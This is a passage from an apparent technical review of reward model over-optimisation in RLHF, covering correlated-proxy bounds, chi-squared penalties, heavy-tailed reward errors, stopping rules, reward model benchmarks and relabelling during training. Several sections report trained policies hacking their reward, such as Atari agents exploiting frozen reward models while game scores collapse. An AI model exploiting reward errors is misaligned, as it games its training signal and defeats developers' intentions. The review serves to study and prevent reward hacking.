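true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

with both gains in standard deviations. This is the main theorem of *Correlated Proxies*. It holds for any trained policy that does only things the reference policy sometimes does.

With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, the square root is 0.8. A proxy gain of 1 then guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.33. A proxy gain of 0.7 doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the lower bound is (0.7 − 0.8)/0.6 = −0.17, so the policy may have become slightly worse.

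Applying the same inequality to the proxy shows that its gain can't exceed √χ², so at χ² = 1 the proxy gain is at most 1. The best guarantee is then 0.33 for a correlation of r = 0.6, 0.63 for r = 0.9, and 0.15 for r = 0.3.

The guarantee also stops holding after a small amount of optimization. For best-of-N with normally distributed proxy scores on a single prompt, χ² is N²/(2N − 1) − 1. The table uses r = 0.6, and its last column gives the true gain if the two rewards are jointly normal, an assumption far more favourable than the worst case.

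| N | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 3.27 | 1.42 | none | 0.85 |
| 64 | 31.3 | 2.34 | none | 1.41 |

Reinforcement learning normally moves the policy much further than this. The less heavily trained of Stiennon and colleagues' two final summarisation policies had a KL of 14 nats. Since χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, its χ² was at least 1.2 million. With r = 0.6, the theorem would guarantee an improvement only if the proxy reward had risen by more than 877 standard deviations. For a rise of three standard deviations to guarantee it, r would have to be above 0.99999. People did prefer those summaries, so the policy improved for reasons that the theorem doesn't capture.

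Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the bound can be useless. For any r between 0 and 1, they construct a case in which some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards, but no policy has a positive guarantee. They also construct a case, for any such r, in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy.

A developer can estimate r by asking people to score a random sample of the reference policy's responses. With 400 scores and a true correlation of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.03. The scores must be numerical, because choices between pairs don't give a correlation directly, and they must reflect the true objective. χ² is harder to estimate because it can depend mostly on responses the reference policy almost never produces. The condition is therefore one of the easier ones to check after light training, but nearly useless after heavy training.

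### Experiments with a chi-squared penalty

The theorem suggests training the policy to maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². χ² rises much faster than the usual KL penalty when the policy does something the reference policy rarely did. Laidlaw and colleagues also calculate χ² from the policy's occupancy measure, which is how often the policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there, while the usual penalty depends only on the choice of action in each situation.

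The difference between the two kinds of penalty matters when small changes in action add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar went far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, within a very general class of penalties on actions alone, none can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same. They can differ when an agent uses tools or holds a conversation, because what happens next no longer depends only on the agent.

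The researchers tested five settings and estimated w by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. In the chatbot setting, a larger reward model served as the true objective. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
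| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Training without a penalty was much worse than not training in every setting. The χ² penalty on occupancy did best in this comparison, and on insulin it came close to the −43.4 achieved by training on the true reward. Its improvement on pandemic restrictions was small compared with that from training on the true reward, which reached −2.65. For the chatbot, its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs.

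Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and reported the one with the best true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward freely could instead use the strength the theorem suggests, √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, but the table doesn't show how well that choice works. In the traffic setting, a version of the χ² penalty that counted situations but not actions reached −2.18, barely better than the reference policy.

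*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the correlation condition. Many true rewards could have a correlation of r with the same proxy. The method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them, and a mathematical reduction makes this problem tractable. If the developer knows that the true reward is a weighted sum of certain features, the method can exclude rewards that don't have this form. The developer can then also see which weights would make the policy score worst.

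In experiments across several environments, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports consistently better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. One would hope for this from a method that optimises the worst case, but the results don't settle which method does better under the reward a developer intends, and the developer still has to supply r.

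### Rare, enormous errors

The usual KL penalty can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as the true reward plus an error and analyzes how common large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

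Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion and average 1,500. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, gains about 15 points of average proxy reward. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats,

which is less than that of best-of-2. With a normally distributed proxy, 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

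A policy can exploit more extreme errors with even less KL divergence. If it writes responses with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts, the gain is still about 15 points, but the KL divergence falls to 0.0024 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily low KL divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy does no better than the reference policy on the true objective, because the two behave almost identically nearly all the time.

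The χ² divergence, by contrast, is about 100,000 for the first policy and 10 million for the second, so it rises as the exploited errors become rarer. This supports Laidlaw and colleagues' choice of penalty, provided the proxy's variance is finite.

Kwa and colleagues show that bad policies with high scores exist, but they don't show that training will find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both keep growing. They consider the failure more likely if the developer holds the KL divergence fixed, because the policy can then raise its score most easily by making its rare errors more extreme.

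Light-tailed errors are safer if they are also independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, as long as the true reward has no upper limit. They prove a similar result for a developer who keeps only responses above a proxy score threshold and keeps raising it, but here the error's tail must be thinner than any exponential. With an exponential tail, the result can fail. If the error exceeds x with probability e^−x and the true reward exceeds x with probability e^−2x, raising the threshold lifts the average true reward from 0.5 to at most 1.

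Independence is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is 0 for unusually good or bad responses, but has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre ones, whose true reward is between −1 and 1. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet almost every response with a very high proxy score is mediocre with a large error, so the average true reward can't keep rising. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall.

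The tails also matter in other theoretical work, but the results on dependence differ. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, the tail of the error determines whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed, but they also give a heavy-tailed example that leads to over-optimisation. The light-tailed result doesn't guarantee that the average true reward keeps rising, because Kwa and colleagues' mediocre responses are a counterexample.

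A developer can only partly test the tails. Kwa and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret. The team also used a search algorithm to find text with an unusually high score. Writing the best such text 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by about 0.02 points, so it was not a useful exploit.

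These tests measured the tail of the reward, not the tail of the error, and a sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens once in a billion responses. Developers can remove heavy tails from the proxy by capping its scores. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but it would hide the enormous losses that an agent trading shares must account for.

### The angle between two rewards

The tail results describe how bad a proxy's errors can be, but not when training begins to do harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule from a geometric account. They represent each policy as a point, given by its occupancy measure. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its total reward rises fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction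 is θ.

Suppose an assistant always has three options: check a fact, polish the wording or do nothing. The true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The angle between them is 60°. The assistant starts by choosing each option with probability one-third, and training follows the steepest increase in the proxy.

| Stage | Check | Polish | Nothing | Proxy reward | True reward |
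|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Doing nothing reaches zero | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At first, training replaces doing nothing with polishing, which raises both the proxy and the true reward. When the probability of doing nothing hits zero, the policy has reached a face of the solid. The only way to raise the proxy further is then to polish instead of checking facts, which lowers the true reward. This happens because no remaining change to the policy raises both rewards, even though neither reward function has changed and no error is unusually large.

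Each time the policy hits a new face it turns further away from the proxy's direction, so it earns less proxy reward for each unit of distance it moves. Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. If the policy's direction of travel is at an angle α to the proxy, and the true reward could lie up to θ on the other side, then the true reward may fall once α + θ exceeds 90°. In terms of quantities a developer can calculate, training should stop when

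gain in proxy reward / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction.

In the example, the length is 1.41 and sin 60° is 0.87, so the threshold is 1.22. The first stage earns 1.41 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold. The second would earn only 0.71, so training stops with a true reward of 1.33. This is the highest on this path, although an assistant that always checked facts would earn 2.

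Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated worlds with randomly chosen pairs of rewards. Training on the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of their 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they chose the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real reward models. The stopping rule prevented all of these drops. But because the rule has to work for every true reward within the angle, it often stopped training too soon. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

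To use the rule, a developer needs the occupancy measure and an upper limit on the angle θ. The developer can estimate the occupancy measure by observing the policy, but in a large environment this can take substantial resources and the estimate can be noisy. The researchers suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward. Estimating θ is harder than measuring the correlation r, because θ depends on every situation the agent could reach, including ones the reference policy never visits. A reward model that is accurate on familiar behaviour and badly wrong elsewhere may have a high r and a large θ. If θ is larger than the developer assumed, the rule may stop training too late, and in the worst case it gives no more protection than training on the proxy without a limit.

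## How to test a reward model before training on it

The known guarantees depend on quantities that developers can rarely measure, such as the angle between two rewards or the frequency of enormous errors, so most developers test a reward model on examples. They set aside some of the comparisons before fitting the model, then measure its accuracy, which is the share of those comparisons where it gives the higher score to the response the judge chose. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate. With 1,000 comparisons and accuracy near 75%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points.

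A reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices has a ceiling below 100% because judges are inconsistent. If the better response in every pair has a reward 1 point higher than the other, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then score about 73%.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Public benchmarks avoid this ceiling by using responses that are clearly right or wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the successor to the widely used RewardBench, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts come from real, unpublished conversations with chatbots, so the models are unlikely to have seen those prompts. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, and passes if that response gets the highest score,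 so random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

The table shows scores for three models from 2025. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average in the paper. The other two are general language models used as judges.

| Domain | What should score highest | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | The response without false statements | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
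| Precise instructions | The response that obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | The correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | The response that rightly complies or refuses | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | The response that stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | All of several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

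The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Otherwise, training might push the policy towards one particular colour more strongly than away from wrong answers.

### From a test score to a trained policy

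A benchmark score is useful only if it predicts what happens when a developer uses the reward model. RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N performance well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that its benchmark scores track best-of-N gains in programming and mathematics.

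The results of reinforcement learning are harder to predict. Malik and colleagues trained a policy against 17 reward models with PPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO level, so a difference of nearly 19 points on the benchmark had little effect on the policy's performance.

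However, some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues had built them from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different starting model from the policy, Tulu 3 8B. Both descend from the same base model, but that did not prevent the failures. The researchers recommend applying the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of using the finished reward model.

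In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in the same training data. Each model served in turn as the true objective, with the other nine as proxies. A proxy's accuracy correlated with the resulting policy's performance at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.64 under PPO. Policies trained on proxies of similar accuracy could still have quite different true rewards.

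The original RewardBench did even worse when checked against human votes. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes an experiment in which nine reward models each picked from 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each model's picks, then collected 12,190 human votes on the trained copies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a worse policy. RewardBench would therefore have been a poor way to choose among them, though nine models are too few to estimate the relationship precisely.

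Accuracy can mislead because it counts every error equally, however much the error affects the policy. In the earlier example of a reward model that wrongly gives one response in a thousand 10 extra points, accuracy on random pairs is 99.9%, yet best-of-1,000 does worse than best-of-100. Average scores can hide the same problem. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that comparing two reward models by their averages misses disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which affect training more.

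### Correct rankings that teach slowly

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still improve a policy arbitrarily slowly.

Suppose a policy chooses between responses A and B, and A is better. The policy gives A a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and training adjusts the number z. If the reward model scores A higher than B by a gap g, the average reward is B's reward plus p × g. Its slope with respect to z is

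slope = p(1 − p) × g.

Both reward models have perfect accuracy, but when p is 0.5, the slope is 0.25 for a gap of 1 and only 0.0025 for a gap of 0.01. With a learning rate of 1, raising A's probability from 50% to 90% takes 13 updates if the gap is 1 and about 1,300 if it is 0.01.

With a KL penalty, training for longer doesn't fix the problem caused by the small gap. When β = 0.05 and the gap is 0.01, the best policy writes A only 55% of the time.

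For more than two responses, the relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the average squared difference between a response's reward and the mean reward. The average is over the responses that the policy writes to a given prompt. In the example it equals p(1 − p) × g², or 0.25 for the large gap and 0.000025 for the small one. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least

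constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3).

The variance here is the variance at the start of training. If it is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The constant depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty and the maximum response length, among other things.

Each response changes the policy in proportion to how far its reward is from the mean. If all the likely responses score about the same, these changes are tiny, and the training objective is nearly flat around the starting policy. Razin and colleagues also show that the slope can't steepen quickly, so training that starts slowly doesn't soon speed up. Their bound gives only a minimum training time. In the two-response case, the small gap makes the variance 10,000 times lower, which makes the minimum time about 22 times longer, but training actually takes 100 times longer.

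Best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This may be one reason accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts PPO results.

### Whether normalising the rewards helps

Developers often rescale rewards to a fixed spread before training. This works if every reward gap is too small by the same factor, but a single scaling factor can't correct a reward model that has large gaps on some prompts and tiny ones on others.

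Razin and colleagues built a reward model of this kind. They started with a strong public reward model, which served as the true objective, and divided its rewards by 1,000 on half the prompts. The ranking stayed perfect. They also trained five ordinary reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and those from an existing dataset. They normalised all the rewards to the same overall scale before training a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

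| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned only from the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

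Even with normalised rewards, training on the reward model that ranked responses perfectly but with shrunken gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. A different normalisation method gave the same pattern, as did multiplying the rewards by a constant in preliminary tests. Larger rewards don't necessarily help, because the algorithm estimates the slope from a few sampled responses, and scaling up the rewards also scales up the random error in that estimate.

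Group relative policy optimisation usually normalises rewards separately for each prompt, dividing by their spread within that prompt's group of responses. In the two-response case, this would turn the gap of 0.01 into a full-sized one. But it would also enlarge a meaningless gap between two equally good responses, so the policy would learn from noise too. The theorem covers only the plain average reward, not this kind of normalisation.

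For the first couple of passes through the data, a learned reward improved the policy faster than the true reward did. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar with simulated robots. With longer training, however, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner than those from the true reward and sometimes reversed. Policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence.

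Reward variance can't replace accuracy as a test of a reward model. Variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass of training, while the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation for accuracy alone was negative, but the comparison included a perfectly accurate model that the researchers had designed to make training slow. In four other versions of the experiment, the correlation for variance alone was only 0.26 to 0.41. Very low variance is a useful warning, but a developer shouldn't choose a reward model just because it has the highest variance.

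### A good teacher for one policy only

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. For example, a reward model might give gibberish a score of 0 and any readable answer a score between 0.98 and 0.99. The variance is high for a weak policy that often writes gibberish, which helps that policy improve, but a competent policy gets nearly the same score for everything it writes, so it learns very little.

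Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and several policies. The table shows the gain in true reward, averaged over three runs, for three policies with about a billion parameters each. "Imitation" means the researchers had trained the policy to imitate good responses, while the Instruct model had already gone through its developer's training.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia, imitation | Llama 3.2, imitation | Llama 3.2 Instruct |
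|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Training on RM-Tulu-V2 raised the true reward the most for one Llama policy and the least for the other. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score was best for only one of the three policies. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance with every policy, and its own score rose the most in training, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

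With a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama Instruct, the differences between the four reward models were within the variation between runs. When the researchers switched to group relative policy optimisation, the differences for the imitation-trained Llama policy also shrank to about that level, though they remained large for Pythia. The choice of reward model therefore doesn't always matter, but no single ranking of reward models holds for every policy. McKinney and colleagues' reward models often failed with agents trained from scratch, which also suggests that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy being trained.

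### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

Generative reward models show a similar gap between judging and teaching. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some reasoned in text before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

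At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out stories written by people. The researchers then used the judges to train policies with an online form of DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes new pairs of stories, the judge picks the better story in each pair, and the policy learns from the choice. They used the gold judge's comparisons of the resulting stories to calculate an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each policy.

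The judges that only answered trained the better policy in 7 of 8 combinations of policy size and judge size, whether the researchers compared the highest rating in each run or the average of the top five. The exception used the smallest policy. The difference in highest rating averaged 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in five of the eight combinations, but these intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

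Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. The accuracy of one reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 training steps, but the version from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained a better policy than the final version.

In another run, the policy's rating by its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460 of training, while its rating by the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. The two scales aren't comparable, but the ratings moved in opposite directions, which is a clear case of over-optimisation.

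Raychev and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In DPO, the size and direction of a wrong verdict's effect on the update depend on the pair of stories, so two judges with the same accuracy can train quite different policies. The researchers didn't measure whether this happened in their experiment.

Their main result depends heavily on the gold judge, which might favor the same kinds of stories as the answer-only judges because it belongs to the same model family as the smaller judges and also answers without reasoning. When a different model compared the best policies from two of the eight combinations, it chose the ones trained by answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the result. No people compared the stories. In one combination, the answer-only judge's best policy was rated highly even though 94% of its stories began with the same line.

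The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the others with supervised learning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found the opposite ranking, and policies trained with reasoning judges reached very high gold scores. It is safer to conclude only that higher test accuracy doesn't guarantee a better trained policy with either kind of judge.

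### Tests that predict over-optimisation better

Choosing better test examples can make accuracy more informative. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for tests that predict how badly a reward model will be over-optimised. They tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where the true objective is a correct answer.

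For each reward model, they selected the best of up to 1,024 solutions and plotted two curves against the square root of the KL divergence, one for the model's own reward and one for the true reward. They defined the degree of over-optimisation as

γ = area between the two curves / area under the true reward's curve.

If the area under the true curve is 2 and the reward model's curve lies above it throughout, with an area of 3, then γ is 0.5. A perfect reward model has a γ of 0. Measuring γ for one reward model required over 500,000 solutions, so the researchers compared 16 tests that needed less computation to see which predicted γ. The table shows r², the share of the variation in γ that each test accounted for, with two different policies.

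| Correct solutions in the test | Wrong solutions in the test | MetaMath-Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One by a person | One by an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by an early version of GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o solution in different styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
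| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The test in the top row comes from the mathematics part of the original RewardBench, and it predicted almost nothing. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens and skipped steps, while its machine-written solutions averaged 407, so a reward model could separate many pairs by style or length without checking the mathematics. Rewriting the human solutions with GPT-4o removed much of this difference. Using wrong solutions from many models helped further, because they contained more varied mistakes than one solution written in three styles.

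Using several correct and several incorrect solutions also makes the test harder to pass by luck. A reward model that scores solutions at random will rank one correct solution above one incorrect solution half the time, but it will rank all three correct solutions above all three incorrect ones only one time in 20.

Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a test only by how well it predicts γ. One test with an r² close to 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO results, while another test reached 0.83. The value of γ comes from best-of-N selection, and reinforcement learning can exploit different errors. The tests and the measurements of γ also used the same set of problems, so the figures may be lower on new problems. In addition, mathematics has a clearer standard of correctness than most tasks that need a reward model.

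### Testing on what the policy will write

A useful test should include responses from the policy the developer intends to train. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on an existing dataset but not on the policy's own responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. The developer can also compute the reward variance from the same responses, without human judgments.

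An experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some evidence against testing a reward model only on the policy's own responses. Such a test predicted PPO results slightly better than a test on RewardBench's original responses did, but it predicted best-of-N results worse. The reward models differed only in how many of their training labels had been randomly flipped, and these errors probably made them worse on all kinds of responses at once. Razin and colleagues' reward models had learned from different kinds of responses, so the kind used in the test mattered more.

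Wen and colleagues found that a fixed number of judgments predicted more when they covered more responses per prompt instead of more prompts. For PPO, the most informative pairs matched a high-quality response with a middling one. This makes sense because training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, and a reward model that can only recognise bad ones will soon stop being a useful guide.

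The starting policy rarely writes such responses, but best-of-N can find them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* uses best-of-N to measure the true quality of each reward model's top-scoring response as the number of candidates rises to 32. If the right answers aren't known, a developer could use human judges. For each of 200 prompts, the policy would write 256 responses, and the developer would take the one the reward model scores highest among the first 4, the first 16, the first 64 and all 256. Judges would then compare each selected response with a random one from the same policy.

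This takes 800 comparisons, or a little over $1,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate of labour cost. If the picks beat the random response 60% of the time at N = 4, 70% at N = 64 and 58% at N = 256, selecting by the reward model's score has begun to favour responses that it overrates. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the test would detect this 12-point fall but could miss a slight one.

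Best-of-256 stays much closer to the reference policy than reinforcement learning usually does, but the two methods are easier to compare by reward score than by KL divergence. The test therefore covers scores roughly up to the average for the best-of-256 picks. Once the policy in training scores higher than that, the developer needs new human judgments of its outputs. This is true even for a reward model with a correction for bias, because researchers have proved that no test on a fixed sample can certify the correction.

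## Correcting the reward model and limiting the policy during training

New human judgments of the policy's outputs can show that a reward model has started to fail, and a developer can also retrain the reward model on them and then continue training the policy. Other remedies need no new judgments. Some limit the policy where the reward model is likely to be wrong, and others remove a known error from the reward.

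### Frozen and updated reward models in Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) compared reward models that kept learning with frozen ones. It extended the 2017 method to nine games. The agent first imitated recordings of human play, then trained against a reward model that kept learning from new comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. Most runs used synthetic comparisons. To test frozen models, the researchers took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

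The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents whose reward model was updated during training, even though its finished reward model had learned from all the comparisons. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose while the game score collapsed.

The updated reward models had loopholes too. Sometimes the game score dropped for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. But once an agent used a loophole often, the behaviour appeared in the clips, the annotator rated it lower, and the next update removed the reward for it. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

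The comparison froze the reward model but also used a new agent. McKinney and colleagues later found that reward models often fail with new agents, so the new agent may have caused some of the damage. The 2017 test in which comparisons stopped early also failed, even though it kept the same agent, so freezing is the more likely cause. Updating the reward model also works only if the annotator can recognise the exploit in a clip of under two seconds. A temporary drop is harmless in an Atari game but could do harm if the agent acts on the world while it trains.

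New labels can also introduce faults. On Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than those trained on synthetic ones. The annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to reward those movements themselves, and the agents got stuck repeating them.

### What each round of relabelling should add

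Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d), to estimate the benefit of relabelling. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose a developer splits the training into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and fits a new reward model to fresh comparisons before each round. One round gains

(d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)),

and k of them together gain

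d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

This is βd ln k more than a single round over the same distance.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must score the current policy's responses as accurately as the first one scored the reference policy's. It also assumes that the distances from each round add up to the total distance, which is plausible because d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in the experiments.

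With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.5 again, a single round peaks at a gold score of 1.36, at d = 2.72. Two rounds over the same total distance would reach 2.30, and four would reach 3.24, since every doubling of k adds 0.94. But if gold scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy at that distance can gain more than √2 × 2.72 = 3.84, even with a perfect reward, and the formula passes this limit at seven rounds. Gao and colleagues say that the estimate can hold only up to some maximum k, because their formula breaks down at very short distances. They left the multi-round experiment to future work.

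The extra term contains β but not α. They interpret β as mostly reflecting the policy leaving the reward model's training data, and α as reflecting the loss to random noise. Relabelling would then fix the first problem but not the second, because each new reward model has its own noise. The policy can also exploit a weak new reward model within a single round, as it did after every update of the reward model trained only on an expert model's scores.

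### Updating without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, a method meant to get some of the benefit of updating the reward model without collecting new labels. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes for each token. These change as the policy changes, so they might help the reward model keep up with distribution shift.

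A small added component combines the hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the response. At the start of training, the score depends entirely on the reward model's representation, and the hidden states gradually gain weight. After each policy update, a program pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as preferred and rejected, and uses these pairs to adjust only the added component and the final scoring layer. Another term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, which tend to shrink as the policy's responses become more alike.

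The table gives win rates after training with RLOO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The chat results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on AlpacaEval 2, and the summaries come from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (the reference policy) | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 27.4% | 50.6% |
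| Updated on its own scores, no hidden states | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

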